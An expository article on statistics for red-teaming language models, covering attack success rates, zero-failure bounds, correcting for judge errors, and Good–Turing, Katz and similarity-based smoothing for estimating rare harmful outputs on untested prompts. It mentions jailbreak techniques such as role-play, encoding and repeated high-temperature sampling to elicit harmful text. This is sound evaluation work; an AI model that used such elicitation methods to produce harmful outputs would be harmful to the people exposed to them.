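# Estimating rare harmful outputs on untested prompts: similarity smoothing and its limits under adversarial search

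## What a failure rate for a language model measures

Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. The working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and in collaboration with the developer. The field has no consensus on what the practice covers or how to assess its results. Red-teaming a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a text prompt, mostly means writing prompts that might elicit harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon. Testers often combine a plain harmful request with a jailbreak, a technique such as role-play or encoding that can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

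Red-teaming began mainly as a way to find examples of harmful outputs. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that testers increasingly use it to produce numbers, especially the attack success rate (the fraction of attacks that worked). No team can try more than a small share of the prompts a model will receive in use, so such a number is useful mainly as an estimate of how often the model will fail on the rest.

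A judge decides which outputs count as harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or (most often, because it is cheap) another language model. In what follows, a failure is an output that a stated judge classes as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which is roughly what an expert would decide after applying the policy carefully. Testers care about the criterion, but they see only the judge's verdicts.

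The same prompt can produce different outputs. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one token at random, appends it and repeats (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026). The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. In one of the paper's examples, repeated sampling from a single prompt gave no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

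Testing one output per prompt can therefore miss many prompts that sometimes produce harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful output for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 of its outputs per request at temperature 1.0, 74.0% of the requests had at least one output that the judge classed as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

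### Four quantities

The basic quantity is the failure probability of a fixed prompt *x*, the chance that one sampled output to it is a failure:

$$f(x) = \Pr[J(y) = 1], \quad y \text{ drawn from the model's outputs to } x,$$

where *J* is the judge, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. It belongs to the model, its settings and the judge together, so a change of temperature or of judge changes *f*.

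The failure rate is the average of *f* over an input distribution *P*, the probabilities with which prompts arrive:

$$R(P) = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x).$$

For a particular list of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Jones and colleagues also define the worst-query risk, which is the largest failure probability on the list, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

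$$W = \max_i f(x_i), \qquad A = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - f(x_i)\bigr).$$

Each factor in the product is the chance that one use does not fail. The model draws its outputs independently, so multiplying the factors gives the chance that none of the *n* uses fails.

These quantities can disagree about which of two models is safer. Take four prompts and two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
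|---|---|---|
| *f* of prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| *f* of prompts 2, 3 and 4 | 0 each | 0.11 each |
| Failure rate, all four equally likely | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Largest *f* | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one use of each | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Model A has the lower failure rate and does worse on the other two measures. If prompt 1 makes up only one use in a hundred, A's failure rate drops to 0.004 while B's stays at 0.11, and A looks far safer. But somebody who knows about prompt 1 and sends it five times gets a failure from A with probability 0.92, against 0.44 for B. (If the prompts are themselves independent random draws from *P*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is $1-(1-R)^n$, which ranks models exactly as the failure rate does. The reversal in the table needs a fixed list.)

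Published comparisons have mixed up these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 0.31 for another. The first attack got 392 outputs per request and needed only one to succeed, while the second got a single output. With 392 tries, a request whose failure probability is just 0.01 yields at least one failure 98% of the time. When they repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single output stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 outputs rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures raised the failure probability of many prompts from practically zero to slightly above it and lowered that of others, so the average barely changed.

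Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful outputs to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled a few times, but to more requests when each was sampled over 1,000 times.

### What zero failures show

A model can pass every prompt in a test even if its true failure rate *p* is above zero. The chance that *n* independent samples all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which stays high as long as *p* is small compared with 1/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this chance for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand passes all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time, and a model with a rate of one in ten thousand does so 94.9% of the time.

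What a clean test does give is an upper bound. Medical statisticians have long used a shortcut for it, the rule of three, which Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. Find the rate at which a clean run would be just 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

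$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Any rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, and in that sense the tester can rule it out with 95% confidence. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

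For a language model, no failures in 3,000 independent samples gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. A model whose rate sits at that bound would produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The bound is not an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million samples without a single failure. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of the interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7.)

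Existing test sets are much smaller than that. By Kaur's figures, a run with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57% for AdvBench and 0.14% for the largest of eight suites, which has 2,100 items. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of work by Jones and colleagues, contrasts thousands of test examples with billions of queries a day in use. The researchers try to bridge that gap by extrapolation. At a million queries a day, even a failure rate of one in a million means one failure a day on average and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

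The bound depends on the outputs being independent. Three thousand outputs to a single prompt bound *f* for that prompt only. To bound *R*(*P*), the tester has to draw 3,000 prompts from *P* and take one output from each. Most tests fall somewhere between, with many outputs or close paraphrases for a modest number of prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of samples per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. For 30 prompts with 100 outputs each and a mild correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 3,000 outputs are then equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound loosens from 0.1% to roughly 1%. The corrected figure is a rough guide rather than an exact interval, but positive correlation within clusters does loosen the bound.

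Kaur gives a published example where it matters whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number that were more harmful than the refusal. The reported figures support a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they do not support a rate per response, which is the rate a user would experience.

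The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the prompts, and red-teamers seldom choose theirs at random.

### Errors by the judge

So far the judge's verdict has been the definition of a failure. For a tester who cares about the criterion behind it, the judge's mistakes matter, and they matter most when harm is rare. Let α be the true rate of harmful outputs, TPR the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate a tester should expect to see:

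$$\text{expected raw rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha).$$

As α goes to zero, the first term vanishes and the raw rate approaches the false-positive rate (FPR). If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a model that never produces harm has a raw rate of 1.0%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a raw rate of about 1.1%. The FPR is a floor on the raw rate, so a raw rate close to it provides very little information about the model.

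Current judges wrongly flag many harmless outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 outputs. The best at catching harm, a classifier built for the HarmBench test set, found 97.4% of the harmful outputs, but its reported precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, also report that language-model judges tended to class safe responses as unsafe. They measured an unsafe-response rate of 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% under attack across eight open models. A judge that wrongly flagged 16% of harmless outputs would give a perfectly harmless model a failure rate of 16%, which is between those two figures.

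Given error rates measured on the kind of output under test, a tester can solve the equation for α:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{raw rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, together with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. When harms are rare, that uncertainty soon accounts for most of the interval's width. Sampling more outputs from the model doesn't reduce it, because estimating the FPR more precisely requires more human labels. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, estimating that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes human labels on about 38,000 harmless outputs.

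It often takes less work to have people read whatever the judge flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this for 6,642 flagged outputs, and the human labelers rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. Heavy sampling makes false flags more likely. A judge that errs on one harmless output in 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one false flag over 10,000 harmless outputs. Angell and colleagues used the same fine-tuned judge as that audit, so some of the requests behind their 74% may be there only because the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output. It is hard to say how many, because they used plain requests, while most of the audit's attacks were jailbreaks, which can distort a model's text in ways that confuse a judge.

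Reading the flagged outputs removes false alarms but doesn't find the harmful outputs the judge missed. If a judge catches a share *s* of harmful outputs, *n* samples with none flagged bound the true rate at 3/(*sn*) rather than 3/*n*. The weakest judge in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* caught 5.9%, so 3,000 samples with none flagged by that judge bound the rate at about 1.7% instead of 0.1%. If nobody has measured *s*, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about judges of customer-transaction agents, for which a judged rate of 0% cannot limit the true rate without independent human labels.

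### Combinations with no samples

Most prompts have never been tested, so even a perfect judge would have no outputs to assess for them. Maple and colleagues crossed 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, with twelve attacks to make 3,168 combinations, which is a large test by current standards. The same organisation's ordinary safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. Crossing the prompts in one language with the same twelve attacks would make at least 288,000 combinations, and 3,168 is about 1% of that. Letting testers apply two different attacks in sequence would multiply the count by another eleven. Rewording requests or continuing conversations past the first reply would increase it further.

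A random sample from *P* can still estimate the average over all these combinations without testing each one, but it gives little information about any particular combination it missed. For such a combination, *n* is 0 and $(1-p)^0$ equals 1 whatever the value of *p*, so every failure probability from 0 to 1 remains possible. A table of failure counts would show zero for it, just as it would for a combination that passed a thousand times. Any estimate for the missed combination has to come from tests of other combinations.

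## Good–Turing estimation and Katz back-off

Engineers who built early speech recognisers had the same difficulty with words. A recogniser has to judge which word sequences are likely, so the engineers counted sequences in a large body of text (a corpus), but new text kept containing sequences that the corpus lacked. Dagan, Lee and Pereira (2008), in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, cite two measurements. In one, researchers counted word pairs in three quarters of the million-word LOB corpus of English and found that 12% of the pairs in the remaining quarter had not occurred in the first part. In the other, researchers at IBM counted word triples in almost 366 million words and calculated that 14.7% of the triples in any new English text would be missing from their counts.

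The natural estimate of the probability that word $w_2$ follows word $w_1$ is the relative frequency $c(w_1,w_2)/c(w_1)$, where *c* is a count in the corpus. This estimate is zero for any pair that never occurred. Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, illustrate the problem with a three-sentence corpus in which "Cher" never comes before "read". A word-pair model multiplies the probability of each word given the one before, so it gives "Cher read a book" a probability of zero. A speech recogniser multiplies that probability by a score for how well the sentence fits the sound, so it can never transcribe the sentence, however clearly someone says it.

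Adding one to every count removes the zeros, but the share of probability given to unseen pairs then depends heavily on the size of the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the first word of a pair occurred 100 times, at least 98% of the probability goes to words that never followed it. A better method has to estimate that share from the data.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing worked out such a method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. Take a sample of *N* items that fall into types. For word pairs, each pair of neighbouring words in the corpus is an item, and each distinct pair is a type. Let $N_r$ be the number of types that occurred exactly *r* times. The Good–Turing estimate treats a type that occurred *r* times as if it had occurred *r*\* times:

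$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{N_{r+1}}{N_r},$$

and gives it the probability $r^*/N$.

Chen and Goodman derive the formula by asking what true probability to expect of a type, given only that it occurred *r* times. Suppose there are *s* types with unknown probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_s$. Type *j* occurs *r* times in *N* independent draws with probability $\binom{N}{r} p_j^r (1-p_j)^{N-r}$. Weighting each type by that chance, and cancelling the binomial coefficient, gives

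$$E[p \mid r] = \frac{\sum_j p_j^{\,r+1}(1-p_j)^{N-r}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,r}(1-p_j)^{N-r}}.$$

Apart from a binomial coefficient, the denominator is the expected number of types that occur *r* times in *N* draws. The numerator has one more factor of $p_j$, which makes it (apart from another coefficient) the expected number of types that occur *r* + 1 times in *N* + 1 draws. Putting the coefficients back,

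$$E[p \mid r] = \frac{r+1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{E_{N+1}[N_{r+1}]}{E_N[N_r]}.$$

The last step replaces the two expected numbers with the observed ones and ignores the difference between *N* and *N* + 1. Multiplying by *N* then gives *r*\*. The formula no longer contains the unknown probabilities, but it depends on the observed $N_r$ being close to their expected values. That assumption is reasonable only when many types share a count, rather than just one or two.

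For types that never occurred, *r* is 0 and the adjusted count is $N_1/N_0$. There are $N_0$ such types, so together they get

$$N_0 \cdot \frac{N_1/N_0}{N} = \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

This estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all types absent from the sample. $N_0$ cancels, so the estimate does not depend on the number of unseen types.

It may look odd that types seen once should carry information about types never seen. To see why they do, take one item out of the sample at random and pretend that it is the next one to arrive. It is new, compared with the other *N* − 1 items, exactly when its type occurred once in the full sample. That is true of $N_1$ of the *N* items, so the share of singletons (types that occurred once) is the rate at which items in the sample would have been new had they arrived last. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing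 Mass*, give the exact version. If $M_N$ is the missing mass after *N* items, then

$$E\!\left[\frac{N_1}{N}\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)^{N-1} = E[M_{N-1}].$$

The same argument explains the rest of the formula. A removed item belongs to a type with *r* other occurrences if that type occurred *r* + 1 times in all. There are $(r+1)N_{r+1}$ such items, and the formula divides this number by $N_r$, the number of types with count *r*.

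The identity holds for every distribution *p*, as long as the items are independent draws from it. It gives the average over many samples, and the value for a single sample can differ noticeably from that average.

### Katz's model

Good–Turing estimation sets the total probability of the unseen word pairs but divides it equally among them. In Chen and Goodman's example, a corpus contains neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou". The two pairs get equal estimates, although "the" is far more common than "thou" and surely more likely to follow "burnish".

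Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component*, solved this for IBM's speech recognisers by falling back on single words. The method takes a little probability from pairs that occurred and divides it among the pairs that did not, in proportion to how common the second word is overall. Writing *r* for $c(w_1,w_2)$, the model is

$$\hat P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \begin{cases} d_r\,\dfrac{r}{c(w_1)} & \text{if } r > 0,\\[2ex] \alpha(w_1)\,P(w_2) & \text{if } r = 0, \end{cases}$$

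where $P(w_2)$ is the share of $w_2$ among all words in the corpus, $d_r$ is a discount and $\alpha(w_1)$ is a normaliser. If $w_1$ itself never occurred, the estimate is simply $P(w_2)$.

Katz treats counts above a cutoff *k* as reliable and leaves them alone, so $d_r = 1$ for $r > k$. About 5 is a good choice for *k* in practice. For smaller counts, Katz imposes two conditions. Each discount must be proportional to the one that Good–Turing estimation would make, so $1-d_r = \mu\,(1 - r^*/r)$ for some constant μ. And the discounts together must free exactly as many counts as Good–Turing estimation assigns to the unseen pairs, which is $N_1$:

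$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} N_r\,(1-d_r)\,r = N_1.$$

Substituting the first condition into the second leaves $\mu\sum_{r=1}^{k} (rN_r - (r+1)N_{r+1})$ on the left. Neighbouring terms of that sum cancel, and what remains is $\mu\,\bigl(N_1 - (k+1)N_{k+1}\bigr)$. Solving for μ gives the discount:

$$d_r = \frac{r^*/r - A}{1 - A}, \qquad A = \frac{(k+1)\,N_{k+1}}{N_1}, \qquad 1 \le r \le k.$$

The $N_r$ come from the whole table of word pairs because the row for a single first word usually has too few entries to give stable values.

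The normaliser makes the probabilities after each first word sum to one. Its numerator is whatever the seen pairs have left over, and its denominator is the overall share of the words that will divide it:

$$\alpha(w_1) = \frac{1-\sum_{w_2:\,c(w_1,w_2)>0}\hat P(w_2 \mid w_1)}{\sum_{w_2:\,c(w_1,w_2)=0}P(w_2)}.$$

Longer sequences work the same way. A model of triples falls back on the pair model for an unseen triple, and the pair model falls back on single words.

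Katz built the model from about 750,000 words of office correspondence and tested it on 100 sentences. He measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model leaves possible at each step, so lower is better. The back-off model scored 117 with word pairs and 88 with triples, compared with 118 and 89 for one rival method and 119 and 91 for another. The differences were small, as was the test set. Chen and Goodman later ran a much larger comparison and found that the first rival method, which takes a weighted average of the pair and single-word estimates, does better on small corpora, while Katz's does better on large ones.

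Katz also tried setting $d_1$ to zero, which treats every pair that occurred once as if it had never occurred. The model performed just as well and needed much less memory. Knowing that a pair had occurred once therefore added almost nothing to word prediction beyond what the frequency of its second word already provided.

### A worked example

Here is an invented corpus with 20 verb–noun pairs:

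| | bread | soup | tea | milk | peaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| drink | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| buy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| sell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 20 |

Six pairs occurred once, two occurred twice, one occurred three times and one seven times. So $N_1 = 6$, $N_2 = 2$, $N_3 = 1$, and the estimated missing mass is 6/20, or 0.30.

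The adjusted counts are $1^* = 2 \times 2/6 = 0.667$ and $2^* = 3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$. The next one fails. No pair occurred four times, so $3^* = 4 \times 0/1 = 0$, and "eat bread", one of the commonest pairs in the table, would get a probability of zero. Katz's cutoff avoids this. With *k* = 2,

$$A = \frac{3 \times 1}{6} = 0.5, \qquad d_1 = \frac{0.667-0.5}{0.5} = \frac13, \qquad d_2 = \frac{0.75-0.5}{0.5} = \frac12.$$

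As a check, the discounts free $6 \times \tfrac23 + 2 \times 2 \times \tfrac12 = 6$ counts, which equals $N_1$.

Now take the row for "eat". "Eat bread" has a count above the cutoff and keeps its relative frequency of 3/4. "Eat soup" gets $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 = 0.083$. That leaves 0.167 for tea, milk and peaches, whose overall shares are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10, or 0.65 together. So $\alpha(\text{eat}) = 0.167/0.65 = 0.256$, and the three unseen pairs get 0.103, 0.038 and 0.026. The other rows follow in the same way (italics mark the pairs that never occurred):

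| | bread | soup | tea | milk | peaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 0.750 | 0.083 | *0.103* | *0.038* | *0.026* | 1 |
| drink | *0.119* | 0.033 | 0.700 | 0.100 | *0.048* | 1 |
| buy | 0.250 | *0.117* | *0.467* | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 |
| sell | *0.333* | *0.133* | 0.167 | *0.200* | 0.167 | 1 |

The unseen pairs get one sixth of the probability after "eat" but two thirds after "sell", because both pairs observed in the "sell" row occurred only once. Averaging the unseen shares across verbs, weighted by how often each verb occurs, gives 0.30 again for the whole table.

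The arithmetic is consistent, but some of the estimates are absurd. "Eat tea" comes out four times as likely as "eat peaches", and more likely than "eat soup", which did occur. The fallback has no information about eating. It gives tea a high estimate because tea is common, and tea is common because people drink it. For any two words that never followed $w_1$, the ratio of their estimates is

$$\frac{\alpha(w_1)\,P(w_2)}{\alpha(w_1)\,P(w_2')} = \frac{P(w_2)}{P(w_2')},$$

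which is the same for every $w_1$. Dagan and colleagues call this an independence assumption: a frequent second word gets a high estimate regardless of the first. It works for "burnish the" and "burnish thou", where the overall frequencies point the right way.

Chen and Goodman give the example of "Francisco", which in some corpora is common but occurs only after "San". The fallback still makes it a likely continuation of any word it has never followed. Kneser and Ney (1995) replaced the frequency of the second word with the number of different words that come before it, which is one for "Francisco". In the table above, every noun follows exactly two verbs, so this correction would give "eat tea" and "eat peaches" the same probability. To rank "eat peaches" higher, a model needs information about what kind of word "eat" is, which Dagan and colleagues get from verbs that behave similarly.

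The model can even give unseen pairs zero probability again. If "drink" had occurred only with "tea", all seven times, that row would contain no count small enough to discount. No probability would be left for the other nouns, so "drink milk" would have probability zero.

### How far off the missing-mass estimate can be

The sum of $N_1/N$ and a margin of error gives an upper limit on the missing mass. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved bounds on how far the missing mass strays from its average, and the bounds hold whatever the distribution. The chance that it exceeds its average by *t* or more is at most $e^{-Nt^2}$. The singleton share can also come out too low. Changing one item in the sample changes the number of singletons by at most two, and a standard inequality then limits the chance of a shortfall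 of *t* or more to $e^{-Nt^2/2}$. Allowing each error a chance of 2.5% and adding the two margins gives, with 95% confidence,

$$M_N \le \frac{N_1}{N} + (1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{N}}.$$

For *N* = 10,000 the margin is 0.046, or about 0.05.

That is good enough for modelling language, where the missing mass is often 10% or more. With 366 million triples, the margin would be about 0.0002 if neighbouring triples were independent, which they are not quite. But with a sample of 10,000, this limit is at least 4.6% even if there are no singletons, so it is useless for a rate of one in a million. The margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of *N*, so a tester would need about 21 trillion samples to reduce it to one in a million.

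Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *On the concentration of the missing mass*, sharpened and simplified the bounds of McAllester and Ortiz. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, proved a bound whose margin shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is at most a constant times its expected value in a sample 224 times smaller, plus a constant times $\ln(1/\delta)/N$. The constants are so large that the second term is about 21,000/*N* at 95% confidence. This is more than 1 for a sample of 10,000, and it falls to one in a million only for a sample of 21 billion.

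Better proofs may well reduce the constants, but Mourtada also shows that a term of the form $\ln(1/\delta)/N$ is usually unavoidable. The term arises because a sample can miss a whole group of rare types by chance, just as a test can miss every failure. At 95% confidence it is about 3/*N*, as in the rule of three, so even an ideal bound of this kind would need as many samples as a test that counts failures.

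### No estimator works for every distribution

These margins are additive, so the estimate might be off by 0.05 whether the true value is 0.5 or 0.000001. For rare events the relative error matters more, since a tester wants to know whether the answer is one in a thousand or one in a million. With a fixed sample size, no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. For example, one distribution might have no rare types and another a single rare type of probability one in a million. A sample of 1,000 will miss the rare type 99.9% of the time, and then nothing in the sample distinguishes the two distributions, even though the missing mass is zero in the first and positive in the second.

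Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator is sure to get close for every distribution, however much data it has. For every estimator, there is a distribution on which the relative error exceeds a fixed level, with probability above a fixed level, at infinitely many sample sizes.

Their proof builds the distribution out of blocks. The first type has probability 1/2. The blocks after it have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and each contains two types. One type has a quarter of its block's probability and the other has three quarters. The proof leaves the order within each block open.

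Two such distributions can agree up to a certain block, of probability *b*, and put that block's two types in opposite orders. Both can then produce the same sample, containing every type up to and including the first one in that block and none after it. The missing mass is the probability of the block's second type plus that of all later blocks, which total *b*. This is $\tfrac34 b + b = 1.75b$ in one distribution and $\tfrac14 b + b = 1.25b$ in the other. An estimator has to give one answer for this sample, and since the two true values differ by a factor of 7/5, the answer must be wrong by at least a sixth of the true value for one of them.

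At a sample size matched to the block, this happens with probability at least 2 in 10,000, however far down the series the block is. The proof then goes through the blocks one at a time, using whichever order makes the estimator fail. This produces a single distribution on which it fails at infinitely many sample sizes.

A 2 in 10,000 chance of being off by a sixth would not trouble a red team. But Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to find the largest error their argument could establish, and their theorem concerns what is possible in principle. In practice, it shows that some assumption about the rare types is necessary, because more data and a cleverer formula cannot replace one.

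They describe two kinds of assumption that are enough. The first is that the expected number of singletons grows without limit as the sample grows. The relative error of the Good–Turing estimate then shrinks to zero. The assumption holds for heavy-tailed distributions, which always have many more rare types to find, such as those where a type's probability falls as a power of its rank. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, which helps explain why the method worked so well for language.

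The Good–Turing estimate $N_1/N$ fails when each type is half as probable as the one before. The expected number of singletons, $N_1$, then stays near 1.4 however large the sample. The actual count is typically between 0 and 3, largely by chance, and doubling the sample doesn't make it less variable.

The second kind of assumption is a smooth formula with few unknowns. If each type's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, and only that fraction is unknown, the common types are enough to estimate it. The formula then gives the probabilities of the rare types, and the relative error goes to zero. This extrapolation depends heavily on the formula being right. No estimator works for the distributions in the impossibility proof, even though they follow the halving rule exactly from block to block and depart from it only in how each block is split. Mossel and Ohannessian similarly prove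 that, for measurements on a continuous scale, no method can learn the probability that the next value will exceed every value so far without assumptions about the tail.

### Unseen events and harmful events

The missing mass is the probability that the next prompt is new, so even a perfect estimate of it would not give the model's failure rate. Suppose a company logs 10,000 user prompts and 9,000 of them occur only once. Good–Turing then estimates that about 90% of future prompts will be new. The model might answer all of these safely or none of them, and the prompt counts can't show which. The missing mass is an upper bound on how often new prompts lead to harm, but a bound of 90% is too high to be useful. It also excludes failures on prompts already in the log, which have to be estimated separately.

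The figure also depends on what counts as a type, so it can change even when the model's safety does not. If two prompts are the same type only when they match letter for letter, nearly every prompt is a singleton and the missing mass is close to 1. If the types are eleven broad kinds of hazard, a modest sample contains them all and the missing mass is close to 0.

Good–Turing estimation can address harm more directly if the types are kinds of output and each kind is either harmful or not. The argument based on removing one item at random applies to any subset of types, so if $H_1$ is the number of harmful kinds that occurred exactly once, $H_1/N$ estimates the total probability of unseen harmful kinds. (Researchers in software testing use the same idea for undiscovered program behaviour.) Six such kinds in 3,000 outputs would suggest that unseen harmful kinds make up about 0.2% of outputs.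 If the test finds no harmful outputs, $H_1$ and the estimate are both zero, and the tester has to fall back on the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% for 3,000 outputs.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the missing mass to derive a minimum expected error rate for language models that have learned from a large body of text but have had no further training. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The singletons are used to estimate how much the text leaves out, and the model cannot infer a missing birthday because one person's birthday is no guide to another's.

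The inference that a model will get unseen facts wrong therefore requires that the facts follow no pattern. Harmful outputs probably do follow patterns. Developers train models to refuse whole classes of request, so a model's answer to one request for a weapon recipe should help predict its answer to the next.

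## Estimating unseen word pairs from similar words

In the invented corpus of verbs and nouns, "eat" and "buy" both occur with "bread", and "buy" also occurs with "peaches". This is weak evidence that people eat peaches. Katz's model can't use it, so Dagan and colleagues built one that estimates the probability of an unseen pair from other words, giving more weight to those with similar patterns of co-occurrence.

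*Similarity-Based Estimation of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* (Dagan, Pereira and Lee, 1994) described a model that estimates the probabilities of unseen word pairs from similar words, and tested it on newspaper text and speech. *Similarity-Based Methods For Word Sense Disambiguation* (Dagan, Lee and Pereira, 1997) compared several ways of measuring similarity. The full account, first published in a journal in 1999, combines the two papers.

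Researchers at IBM had tried sorting words into classes and pooling the counts within each class, but a class average hides differences between its members. "Red" mostly behaves like other colour words, but it has its own pattern with "apple" and "banana". Dagan and colleagues therefore gave each word its own set of neighbours.

### The weighted average

The model keeps Katz's discounts, so it reserves the same amount of probability for unseen pairs. It differs in how it divides that amount. For a pair that never occurred, the estimate is

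$$\hat P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \alpha(w_1)\,Q(w_2 \mid w_1),$$

where *Q* replaces Katz's overall frequency $P(w_2)$ and $\alpha(w_1)$ is again the normaliser.

*Q* comes mainly from the neighbours of $w_1$. If $S(w_1)$ is the set of neighbours and $W(w_1,w_1')$ is the weight of neighbour $w_1'$, the similarity estimate is

$$P_{\text{SIM}}(w_2 \mid w_1) = \frac{\sum_{w_1' \in S(w_1)} W(w_1,w_1')\,P(w_2 \mid w_1')}{\sum_{w_1' \in S(w_1)} W(w_1,w_1')}.$$

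A word is therefore likely to follow $w_1$ if it tends to follow the words most similar to $w_1$. In the newspaper experiment the weight was

$$W(w_1,w_1') = 10^{-\beta D(w_1 \| w_1')},$$

where *D* is a divergence that is zero for two words with identical behaviour and grows as they differ. The parameter β sets how fast the weight falls. At β = 4, each extra 0.25 of divergence cuts it tenfold.

Two more parameters limit the set of neighbours. It contains at most *k* words, the nearest ones, and each must have a divergence below a threshold *t*. The last parameter, γ, mixes in some of Katz's original estimate:

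$$Q(w_2 \mid w_1) = \gamma P(w_2) + (1-\gamma)\,P_{\text{SIM}}(w_2 \mid w_1).$$

With γ = 1, this is Katz's model. Dagan and colleagues found that giving the overall frequency a small weight helped, apparently because the similarity estimate was less accurate when $w_1$ was rare.

Suppose a word has three neighbours, and β = 4:

| Neighbour | Divergence | Weight | Probability of $w_2$ after it | Weight × probability |
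|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.398 | 0.020 | 0.00796 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.00079 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.00100 |
| Total | | 0.566 | | 0.00975 |

The estimate is 0.00975/0.566, or about 0.017. Neighbour C has by far the highest probability for $w_2$, but it gets little weight because it is so distant. A plain average of the three would be 0.042. Lowering β to 1 raises the estimate to 0.029, and as β grows the estimate approaches 0.020, neighbour A's probability. If $w_2$ makes up 0.1% of the corpus and γ is 0.15, mixing in the overall frequency lowers the estimate from 0.017 to 0.015. The normaliser α then scales the result.

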